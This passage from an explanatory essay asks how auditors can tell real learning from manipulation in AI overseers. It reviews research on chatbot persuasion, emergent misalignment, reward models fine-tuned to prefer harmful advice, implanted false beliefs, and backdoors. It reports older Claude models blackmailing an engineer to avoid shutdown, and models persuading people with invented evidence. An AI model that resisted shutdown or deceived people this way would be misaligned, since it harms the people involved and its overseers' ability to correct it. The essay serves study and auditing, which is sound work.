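One finding seems to support the heuristic, or at least its underlying idea that people change their minds in response to reasons. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same three researchers who ran the 2024 study, compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. Seven of the versions reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even when the chatbot announced that it was trying to change the person's mind. The eighth, in which the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, had no effect.

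This makes it less likely that people were only being polite or giving way to a confident tone. But even if an overseer's verdicts respond only to what is presented as evidence, a broad change in them may not reflect real evidence. The experiments in both directions show that invented evidence can be as persuasive as real evidence, since a person in the middle of a conversation usually has no way to check. Participants rated the chatbot as more informative when it was arguing for a conspiracy theory.

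Persuasion doesn't always require many facts, either. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump when Costello and colleagues ran their experiment, but the chatbot still reduced belief in conspiracy theories about him. It relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on pointing out how little anyone knew yet. That is a legitimate reason to be less confident, and it applies to any breaking story. This may explain why people who heard the argument were less suspicious after the second attempt on Trump's life, although the experiment did not test which arguments caused the effect to carry over.

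### Undoing the false beliefs

After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. Participants then talked to a second chatbot, whose task was to find and rebut each false claim. It had the whole earlier conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions. By the end, people typically believed the theory less than they had before the experiment.

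In the fourth experiment, people whom a chatbot had argued out of a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their beliefs stayed changed. The correction therefore distinguished true from false persuasion, while the average size of the change did not. This makes correction a promising check for auditors.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The warning probably accounted for some of the effect, since learning that a chatbot may have deceived you is a reason to distrust everything it told you. The corrective chatbot also had exact information about the first one's instructions, which an auditor usually would not have.

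In the correction experiments, the researchers measured general conspiracy belief only before and after the first conversation, so it is unclear whether the correction also reversed the change in general belief. If it did not, an overseer could stop believing a false claim but keep the suspicions it had caused.

### Policy issues and long-term use

Conspiracy theories may be unusual, because people who believe one tend to believe others, so political issues would be a useful comparison. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), British participants used either a chatbot or an internet search to investigate two topics chosen at random from four. They rated their beliefs about all four before and after. Chatbots instructed to persuade or flatter changed participants' beliefs no differently from chatbots without such instructions.

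The two topics people did not investigate served as the baseline. This is a good way to measure what they learned about the other two, but it makes spillover hard to detect. If reading about climate change also changed someone's views on a baseline topic, subtracting the baseline would remove part of the effect. The main experiment with content moderators had the same problem.

All the conspiracy conversations were also short, and in the experiments that ran in both directions, half lasted less than about ten minutes. An overseer may work with the same system every day for months, which could affect her general outlook in ways a single conversation does not. Her beliefs might shift further as one change led to another, or she might come to recognize the system's habits and resist them. Researchers can't deliberately mislead people for months to find out. They can observe people who already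 use chatbots heavily, but those people may have started with a different outlook.

### What spillover can distinguish

Spillover helps an auditor tell whether someone's beliefs have changed or only one answer has. Someone who lowers her rating of a single theory to please a chatbot has little reason to change how she rates a dozen others, or to keep those ratings lower for two months. If her other ratings change, something more general has probably changed, such as what she believes about governments or how readily she trusts official accounts.

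A broad change in belief does not show whether the change was learning. That depends on whether the persuasion would have worked just as well if the evidence had pointed the other way. Some evidence suggests that the chatbot in the 2024 study would have been less persuasive in that case. In a second sample, about 1% of people named a conspiracy that really occurred. The chatbot was also instructed to argue them out of it, but their belief did not fall. The estimate for this tiny group is very uncertain, though it differed significantly from the effect on everyone else.

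The evidence also seems to have influenced GPT-5.2 more than its instructions did. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

The version of GPT-4o with fewer refusals fails the test because it persuaded people about equally well in whichever direction the researchers chose. It fails even for the people it talked out of a false theory, whose beliefs became more accurate only because the researchers had assigned them to that group. Their general conspiracy beliefs also fell, just as belief in undiscussed theories had fallen in the 2024 study.

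## Does narrow training change an AI overseer's judgments broadly?

Researchers can test how far the effects of misleading training spread in an AI model, though they can't mislead people for months to run a similar test. They save a copy of the model, train the original on a small set of false or one-sided examples, and compare the two. This further training, called fine-tuning, has lasting effects because it changes the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior. Reading a persuasive answer doesn't change those numbers, so its effects end with the conversation.

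### Keeping an exact snapshot

Unlike a person, a saved copy doesn't get tired or remember the first test. The auditor can also ask both versions the same question fifty times and compare the averages, so random variation in single grades matters less.

The snapshot has to include the overseer's instructions as well as the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell whether a change in scores comes from an AI judge or from the system it grades. In some of its experiments, a smaller model replaced the judge. In others, the model stayed the same but its prompt told it to score more strictly. An auditor who had saved only the model would be unable to explain those stricter grades.

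The test items have to stay the same too. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged AI judge can agree with people less over time because users start to send different kinds of cases. An evaluator who compared last month's grades with this month's would confuse this shift in cases with a change in the judge.

Most research on narrow training measures what a model writes rather than how it grades. This is only indirect evidence about overseers, because giving bad advice and approving of it are different tasks. One recent study did test judges, and its results are more dramatic than most.

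### Insecure code and the course-material control

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

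Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two sets of examples contained nearly the same code but implied different intentions in whoever was writing it. An auditor therefore can't predict how far a change will spread from the topic of the training examples alone.

### A reward model trained on bad advice

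A reward model scores answers to questions. Developers use these scores in place of human ratings when they train other models, so a reward model is an overseer. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two widely available reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. One answer in each pair was sound and the other was plausible but harmful, and the labels marked the harmful one as better.

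In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old has had her first seizure during a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have a doctor see the child that day. The harmful answer correctly identifies the likely cause but says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

Puri and Prakash then tested the reward models on advice in eight fields. A different AI model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models could not succeed by recognizing one writer's style. For comparison, they trained another copy on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the labels favored the more polite one. The table shows how often the reward model built on Meta's Llama preferred the harmful answer.

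| Field tested | Before training | Trained on harmful medical answers | Trained on harmful financial answers | Trained on polite medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Finance | 0% | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home safety | 0% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Law | 0% | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Relationships | 0% | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.5% | 17% | 37% | 0.1% |

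After training on false labels in one field, the reward model also preferred harmful answers in the seven fields that were absent from training. It did so 86.0% of the time after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The same thing happened to the medical overseer in the wish case, who changed her grades on insulin after hearing stories about leaving hospital. An auditor using the coherence heuristic would conclude that the reward model had learned something about giving advice.

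The spread had limits. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reward model usually still preferred the sound answer. It lost 6.6 to 11.0 points on the safety part of a standard test for reward models, but did not start choosing unsafe answers in general. It seems to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than every kind of harm. Its overall score fell by only about 5 points and stayed above that of the other, untouched reward model, so a routine quality check could easily have missed the problem.

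The politeness training had a different broad effect. It reduced sound answers' average lead over harmful ones from 37 points before any training to 3 points afterwards, although the reward model still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of pairs. Subtracting the average change on the negative controls would not correct for this, because the scores moved closer together instead of all rising or falling. An auditor should therefore check whether the overseer now ranks answers differently, as well as how much its scores have changed.

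The timing of an audit also matters. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between scores had already shrunk, but the Llama reward model still scored the harmful answer higher in at most about 8% of pairs, so an audit of its verdicts at that point would have found little wrong.

Puri and Prakash also trained the ordinary language model from which the Llama reward model was built on the same pairs. They measured its preference by the probability it assigned to each answer. Its preference for harmful answers rose from 24.8% to at most 71.2%, while the reward model's rose from zero to at least 87.6%. Studies of what models write may therefore understate how much narrow training can change how they grade. This is tentative because the two measures differ, both reward models came from the same laboratory, and almost every result comes from a single training run.

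### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

Experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was public failed to predict it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model trained on bad advice in one field doesn't just learn to give bad advice in that field.

They found that a model can learn this narrow solution, but only if the training includes an extra penalty:

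training loss = error on the training examples + λ × KL divergence from the original model

Training minimizes this total. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model learned the general solution, giving bad answers on many topics. The general solution also fitted the training examples better and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

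This undermines the argument that a broad change takes a manipulator more work than a narrow one. Someone who fine-tunes a model on bad examples may get the broad change without extra effort, and would have to work harder to keep it narrow.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easier way to keep the effects of training narrow. They trained a model on risky financial advice using different learning schedules, which control how much each training step changes the model. No schedule produced a model that fitted the examples equally well and behaved clearly better on other topics.

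### Is the model adopting a character?

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text, and that bad examples make it act more like a reckless or malicious one. Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. The model processed the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two runs was similar across four unrelated fields, including code and sports.

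Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this pattern of activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the reckless pattern to a model without any bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results are good evidence that the pattern is involved in emergent misalignment. But blocking it also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the field it was being trained on. The block may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, so the experiment does not show how to keep a narrow lesson while preventing its spread. Nadaf's versions of the insecure-code experiment did not reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the course-material version did so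 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that trained models gave their most harmful answers to the questions most similar to their training examples, and they reject the idea that the models take on an evil character. They measured the similarity of 822 test questions to the training examples using the original model's internal activity. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. When they instead instructed models to act out a character, harmfulness did not depend on distance.

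The format of the examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, and found that examples in code format caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment across their tests.

For an auditor, then, breadth is a matter of degree. An audit item may be about a different subject from the training examples but still be close to them for the model, because both are requests for advice. If every item has the same format as the training examples, the change will probably look broader than it is.

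### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on risky financial advice, but found that the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching the lengths, Rao and colleagues could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

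A larger comparison suggests that the effect is real but varied. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behavior. So the spread came from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning in general.

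Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. An auditor who reports only how many verdicts changed would miss this. Two overseers might each change a fifth of their verdicts, one because it had started to excuse deception and the other because it had started approving dangerous advice.

Some changes also look narrow only because the auditor tested them under ordinary conditions. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. The tested remedies included mixing harmless examples into the bad training data and training the model on good behavior afterwards. An auditor who finds no change on unrelated topics should therefore retest some of the items in the format of the training examples.

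### Economics answers that change political opinions

All the harmful training sets contained answers that a careful reader could have recognized as bad. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material that such a reader would accept. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had each answered from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. The answers were dry and academic, stuck to economics and made claims that an economist could defend. They then fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

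To measure how far the effect reached, they asked the original and the trained models questions on many other topics. Another AI model scored each answer for its political leaning, with higher scores further to the left. For each question, the shift was:

shift = average score after training − average score before training

They averaged these shifts within each category of question and counted a category as changed if its average differed significantly from zero. They measured breadth by the number and variety of changed categories. This is close to the comparison in an audit, except that it applies to a model's own opinions instead of its grades.

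The right-leaning model moved to the right in most categories, including criminal justice and medicine, and the left-leaning model moved to the left. The average shifts across the political categories were −0.19 and +0.17. Shifts on everyday matters such as food and vacation plans were smaller. Answers to the negative controls, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. The shifts in a smaller Google model were in the same directions but were only −0.04 and +0.09.

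Part of the spread from political training to other judgments had no possible connection to evidence. Graham and colleagues asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road or which way to stir a pot. Models with right-leaning training chose right and clockwise more often, and those with left-leaning training chose left and counterclockwise more often. This change is broad and follows one theme, but the theme exists partly because "left" and "right" refer to both politics and physical direction.

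Even training on the balanced answers moved the model to the right. An auditor's estimate of the shift would therefore depend on whether they compared against the model trained on balanced answers or the original model.

Graham and colleagues also compared training with few-shot prompting, in which they gave the original model five question-and-answer pairs from the training set in its prompt, without further training. They repeated this with five random selections. On new economics questions, the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that training had produced. On other topics they produced less, and for the right-leaning answers they usually produced little. So an overseer that only reads one-sided material may change its verdicts mainly on that subject, while training on the same material changes its verdicts on other subjects too. The comparison is uneven, though, because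 the prompt contained five examples and the training set contained 200.

### Broad but not wholly coherent

Two further tests rated how extreme the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. One had 85 questions about hard-right views, and the other had 85 about hard-left views.

| Model | Hard-right test | Hard-left test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
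| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning model's score rose by 0.19 on the hard-right test and by 0.20 on the hard-left test. If it had only adopted a conservative outlook, its hard-left score should not have risen. Many of the questions encouraged extreme answers, so the training may also have made the model more likely to go along with what the user seemed to want. That doesn't fully explain the results, because the model also gave extreme answers to 28% of neutral questions about its opinion of various groups, compared with 0% for the original model.

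An auditor who tested only for movement to the right would have concluded that the shift was coherent. They would have found the inconsistency by adding items on which the suspected principle predicts no change or a change in the opposite direction.

A separate experiment by Graham and colleagues shows why results need to be compared with negative controls. They trained a model on accurate food-safety answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine, then scored how credulous or wellness-minded its other answers were. The score rose by 0.49 on health and 0.21 on science, but also by 0.27 on the negative controls. Subtracting the controls' increase leaves 0.22 for health and −0.06 for science, so the apparent spread to science disappears.

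The subtraction may remove too much, since a wellness tone could affect an answer about almost anything, including jigsaw puzzles. Tone alone also doesn't explain all of the training's effects. Although the food-safety answers it was trained on were true, the model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. An overseer with the same training might well approve of answers that sympathize with a delusion instead of correcting it.

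None of this fits the definition of genuine learning. A good argument for lower taxes is some evidence about taxes, almost none about criminal justice, and none about which way to stir a pot. The economics examples were defensible, but the change went far beyond what they supported.

### Old names for birds

A 2025 experiment shows the same thing with examples that are not political or harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

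The model's new answers fit together well because a single assumption about the date explains both the bird names and the telegraph, but that assumption is false. An overseer with this training might mark down a medical answer for recommending antibiotics, and an auditor would find that its verdicts had changed broadly and coherently.

### Implanting a false fact

So far, the changes have mostly involved values or a way of speaking. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single false fact can spread in the same way. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Llama. The claims ranged from plausible (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) to blatantly wrong (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square).

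They compared three methods: writing a persuasive prompt that stated the claim, directly editing the parts of the model that store the fact, and training the model on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The training data also included 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much a model treats an implanted claim like something it really knows. They tested part of this by asking questions that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model that believed people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven, and should allow for extra wear when estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

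They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false and asking it to answer from common sense. In another test, a second AI model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing against the belief.

| Method | Did the claim affect related answers? | Did it survive a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Yes | Usually not |
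| Direct edit | Mostly not | Usually not |
| Training on documents | Yes, though less for blatant falsehoods | Yes, except for some blatant falsehoods |

A false claim can therefore change many related answers, as a true one would. When the implanted claims were plausible, the model's internal activity also resembled its activity for facts it had learned normally. An auditor could not have told that these claims were false from how far they spread, how well the model defended them or the model's internal activity.

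The direct edits show that how far a change spreads also depends on the method used to change the model. The same false claim stayed local after a direct edit but spread after training on documents. A correct edit might stay local for the same reason, and someone using the coherence heuristic would then mistake a correction for manipulation.

Challenging the model was still useful in some cases. Claims that came only from a prompt affected related answers, but the model usually abandoned them when it had to defend them. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. So an auditor who finds a broad change should ask the overseer to criticize its new belief as well as apply it.

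Training on documents can also have side effects unrelated to the claim they make. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general knowledge and math tests did not noticeably change. This change is broad but does not follow from the implanted fact. Auditors could include similar questions, but they would first need to know whether training on documents about a true fact has the same effect.

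Implanted beliefs also give a model only limited protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent emergent misalignment in models that learned to cheat on their tasks. A belief can pass tests of depth and still have little effect on how later training changes a model's behavior.

### Good training that stays narrow

Good training can also spread, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends on what the training contains. The experiments used older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

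To reduce the bad behavior, researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in similar dilemmas. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it down to about 1%. But training on dilemmas so similar to the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behavior.

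A different set of examples, in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. The model itself was not in a dilemma, but this training improved its behavior on the original test as much as the larger set had, with less than a twentieth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

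Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right often teaches more than examples of the action alone. Similarly, in the dart experiment, children who had heard why light bends could adjust to a new depth. This gives some support to the idea that understanding generalizes further than imitation. But in the reward-model experiment, the effect of the bad medical answers spread to seven other fields even though the training didn't explain why harm is good, so a model doesn't need an explanation to generalize.

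Good training has also had narrow effects in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. If an overseer improved in this way, its verdicts would get better only on cases like those in its training, and an auditor who followed the coherence heuristic would restore the older, worse version.

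## When should real learning change only a few verdicts?

A narrow improvement can mean that training failed to teach a general lesson, as it probably did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or that there was only a small lesson to learn. To tell which, an auditor needs to know which verdicts ought to change if what the overseer learned is true. This set of verdicts is the expected scope of the exposure, and for the fabricated drug trial it is very small.

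### How one verdict depends on another

The diagram shows what the medical overseer's grades depend on in the trial case. A line joins two things when one affects how likely the other is.

```
                  general rate of trial fraud
                  /                         \
   migraine trial fabricated?      other trials fabricated?
              |                              |
    migraine drug works?             other drugs work?
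              |                              |
   grades: migraine drug            grades: other drugs

   laboratory tests ---- grades: migraine drug with alcohol
```

No path connects the migraine trial to the answers about alcohol, so learning of the fraud gives her no reason to regrade them. Whether she should regrade the answers about other drugs is less clear, because a path connects the migraine trial to the other trials through the general rate of fraud.

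Whether news should travel along that path depends on the belief in the middle. Suppose she knows that researchers fabricate exactly 2% of trials. The migraine fraud then tells her nothing about a trial of an antibiotic, which still has a 2% chance of being fabricated. Statisticians call this conditional independence:

P(other trial fabricated | migraine trial fabricated, rate is 2%) = P(other trial fabricated | rate is 2%)

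If two verdicts depend on each other only through a third belief, and that belief does not change, new evidence about one verdict should not change the other.

A small detail can widen the set of grades that should change. If the researchers who made up the migraine trial also ran the trials of an asthma drug, the evidence for both drugs depends on their honesty. She should now trust them much less, so she should lower her grades for the asthma drug too. An auditor who knew only that a trial was fabricated would misjudge which grades should change.

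### Can any fact bear on any other?

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. When a prediction fails, logic alone does not determine which of the beliefs behind it was wrong, so a person could in principle revise any of them. This view, known as holism, is an objection to ruling any verdict out of scope. The overseer never knows the rate of fraud exactly, so her belief about it, which is in the middle of her network, always changes a little.

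That is true, but the auditor also needs to know how much it moves. Imagine two overseers who both think that researchers fabricate 2% of trials. One has read about investigations of 1,000 trials, 20 of which turned out to be fabricated. The other has read about only 50, of which one was fabricated. If each treats the migraine trial as one more investigated trial, her new estimate is:

new estimate = (fabricated trials + 1) / (investigated trials + 1)

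Suppose also that each grades an answer from 0 to 8 points, in proportion to the probability that its supporting trial is genuine rather than fabricated.

| What she knew before | Old estimate of fraud | New estimate | Fall in her grade for another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fabricated trials in 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.01 points |
| 1 fabricated trial in 50 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 0.15 points |

The second overseer should change her other grades almost twenty times as much as the first, although both had the same opinion and heard the same news. How broadly an overseer should change her verdicts depends on what she already knew, so a broad change that is reasonable in a newcomer can be suspicious in someone with long experience.

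Neither change would show up in an audit, because a difference between two classes of twenty items had to be about 1.4 points to be detected. One fraud could lower her other grades that much only if it raised her estimate to nearly 20%, and it could do that only if the estimate had rested on the equivalent of fewer than five trials. An auditor can therefore accept Quine's point and still predict no detectable change.

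The calculation assumes that the migraine trial came to her attention by chance. If an assistant searched thousands of trials for a fabricated one, it was almost certain to find one, and even the less experienced overseer should end up well below 3.9%.

### Minimal change and relevance

Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the problem more abstractly, asking which of her beliefs a person should give up when she learns something that contradicts them. The standard theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, treats her beliefs as a set of sentences. To accept a new sentence, she first removes enough old ones to avoid a contradiction, then adds the new one and everything that follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), she should give up beliefs only when forced to,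 and then as few as possible.

Gärdenfors also proposed an order for giving up beliefs. Laws of nature explain far more than single facts do, so when a law and a single fact can't both be true, a person should usually keep the law. If people follow this advice, much of their learning won't change their general principles, whereas under the coherence heuristic learning should be broad.

AGM's formal rules do not fully enforce this restraint. When new information contradicts a person's beliefs, the rules allow her to discard everything she believed before and keep only the new sentence and its consequences. The medical overseer could learn that the migraine trial was fabricated, forget everything she knew about surgery, and still satisfy the rules. Kourousias and Makinson note in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (2007) that even AGM's main method of revision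 can disturb irrelevant beliefs.

The remedy comes from Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*. Parikh requires that when someone's beliefs divide into groups about separate subjects, with no belief connecting the groups, news about one subject must leave the other groups unchanged. For example, suppose someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and finds that Susan isn't beautiful. This gives them no reason to change their mind about Barbara.

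But suppose she had also believed that Barbara made her money as the agent for Susan, a beautiful model. The two beliefs now belong to one group, so she may have to reconsider Barbara's wealth. The news is the same in both versions, and only her earlier beliefs differ.

Parikh proved that every set of beliefs has a single finest division of this kind, and that a person can obey both the relevance condition and the AGM rules. According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), relevance has since become a design criterion for practical revision methods. Parikh also mentions the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that people have to keep their beliefs in separate groups and cited Quine in support. So even a holist can accept that nobody checks every belief against every new piece of information.

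It is hard to tell from the snapshot, however, which answers a new fact is relevant to, because two people can give the same answers but connect them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe treats these beliefs as separate, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both then learn that the party will oppose it. Abe should still expect Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob should now expect her to vote against it.

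An auditor who had recorded only Abe and Bob's two original answers would have found no difference between them. Abe's change would then look narrow and Bob's broader, though both responded correctly. To detect such differences, the auditor can include conditional questions in the first test, such as how Smith would vote if her party opposed the subsidy.

### Learning an exception to a moral rule

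Moral verdicts can also change narrowly for good reasons. Suppose the medical overseer gives high grades to answers that tell patients their full test results. She then reads about a patient who asked not to be told whether she carries the gene for an incurable disease. The overseer decides that an answer revealing the result to that patient deserves a low grade. Her other verdicts about honesty stay the same, so the coherence heuristic would classify the new one as a product of manipulation.

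The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that reasons often work this way. A consideration that favors an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. Similarly, informing the patient may count in an answer's favor only if she wants to know.

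Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. It gives an auditor grounds to expect that a moral lesson will not generalize, which is nearly the opposite of what Quine's holism implies for an audit.

Other philosophers think Dancy goes too far. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that some reasons are constant and that causing an animal to suffer, for example, always counts against an action. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that reasons could vary with context and still follow general principles, such as "humor counts in favor of a remark unless the remark is offensive."

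This disagreement matters less to an auditor than it may seem, because nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If the woman's request made the difference, it should make a similar difference elsewhere. For example, the overseer should also mark down an answer that reveals a baby's sex to parents who asked not to know, unless she can find something else that separates the cases. So an exception also has an expected scope, which usually covers more than one item.

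The auditor can therefore ask what made the case different, then look for other items with the same feature. An isolated verdict is more suspicious if the overseer neither explains it nor judges similar cases the same way, but even then it doesn't prove manipulation. Many particularists compare moral judgment to perception, and a person may see that an answer is wrong before she can explain why.

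### Corrections that change one belief

Several large experiments show people accepting a correction and changing little else. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two 2016 surveys, with 1,203 and 2,983 people, about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising. Some participants read an article with only his claims, and others read a version that added official figures showing a long decline. Among Trump's supporters in the smaller survey, the average belief that crime had risen fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, but their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

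In a second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, a fact-check of Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio made participants' beliefs about unemployment there more accurate. Five days later, his supporters were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but no less likely to plan to vote for him.

Some voters could reasonably keep supporting Trump after learning that he had exaggerated about crime. A voter may choose a candidate for his party, his tax plans or the judges he would appoint, none of which depends on the crime rate. If she already assumed that politicians exaggerate, she learned little from one more exaggeration, just as the experienced overseer learned little from one more fraud. But the averages also include voters who backed Trump mainly because they thought crime was rising. They had lost their main reason, so their support should have weakened.

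Another result looks more like a failure of reasoning. In the smaller survey, Trump supporters who saw the official figures moved their beliefs about crime toward those figures, yet they rated federal crime statistics as less accurate than supporters who had read only Trump's claims did (2.7 against 3.0 on a four-point scale). In the larger survey, the drop in rated accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

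In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how far a correction spreads. After Arizona's 2022 election for governor, the losing side claimed that problems with ballots in Maricopa County had affected only conservative areas. Half of 2,896 participants read a fact-check of this claim, and the rest read about birdwatching.

| Belief | Effect of the fact-check, on a four-point scale |
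|---|---|
| Only conservative areas had problems | −0.270 |
| The winner in Arizona won by fraud | −0.061 |
| Votes in the 2022 national election were counted accurately | −0.025 (could be chance) |
| Votes in the 2020 national election were counted accurately | −0.013 (could be chance) |

The correction had a small effect on a closely related belief and no detectable effect beyond it. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a sizable undetected effect. For confidence in the 2022 national count, the upper end of the effect's 95% confidence interval was +0.008, or 3% of the direct effect. By comparison, when a chatbot argued people out of one conspiracy theory, the effect on theories it hadn't discussed was over a quarter as large as the direct effect.

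For many participants, this narrow result was right. Maricopa is one county out of more than three thousand, and a false rumor about its ballots is weak evidence about elections elsewhere. Just over half of the participants had already chosen the highest level of confidence in the national count, so their ratings could not rise.

If a person believes fraud is widespread because she has heard fifty rumors of it, losing one of them should barely affect her belief. But if she hears all fifty corrected and treats each correction as a minor exception, she will keep the belief after losing all the evidence for it. Each step would look reasonable to an auditor who compared only consecutive tests, so the auditor should also compare the latest verdicts with the oldest snapshot.

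Carey and colleagues discuss both explanations. Reasonable updating can leave a general belief unchanged when the evidence is weak, but people also often fail to notice that their specific and general beliefs conflict. They cite other corrections that did change broader views. In one study, correcting people's mistakes about the content of refugee policy changed their attitudes to immigration, while correcting mistakes about the policy's outcomes did not.

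### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Philosophy classes offer a test of whether people act on moral arguments. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read and discussed an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms. The other read and discussed an article arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries.

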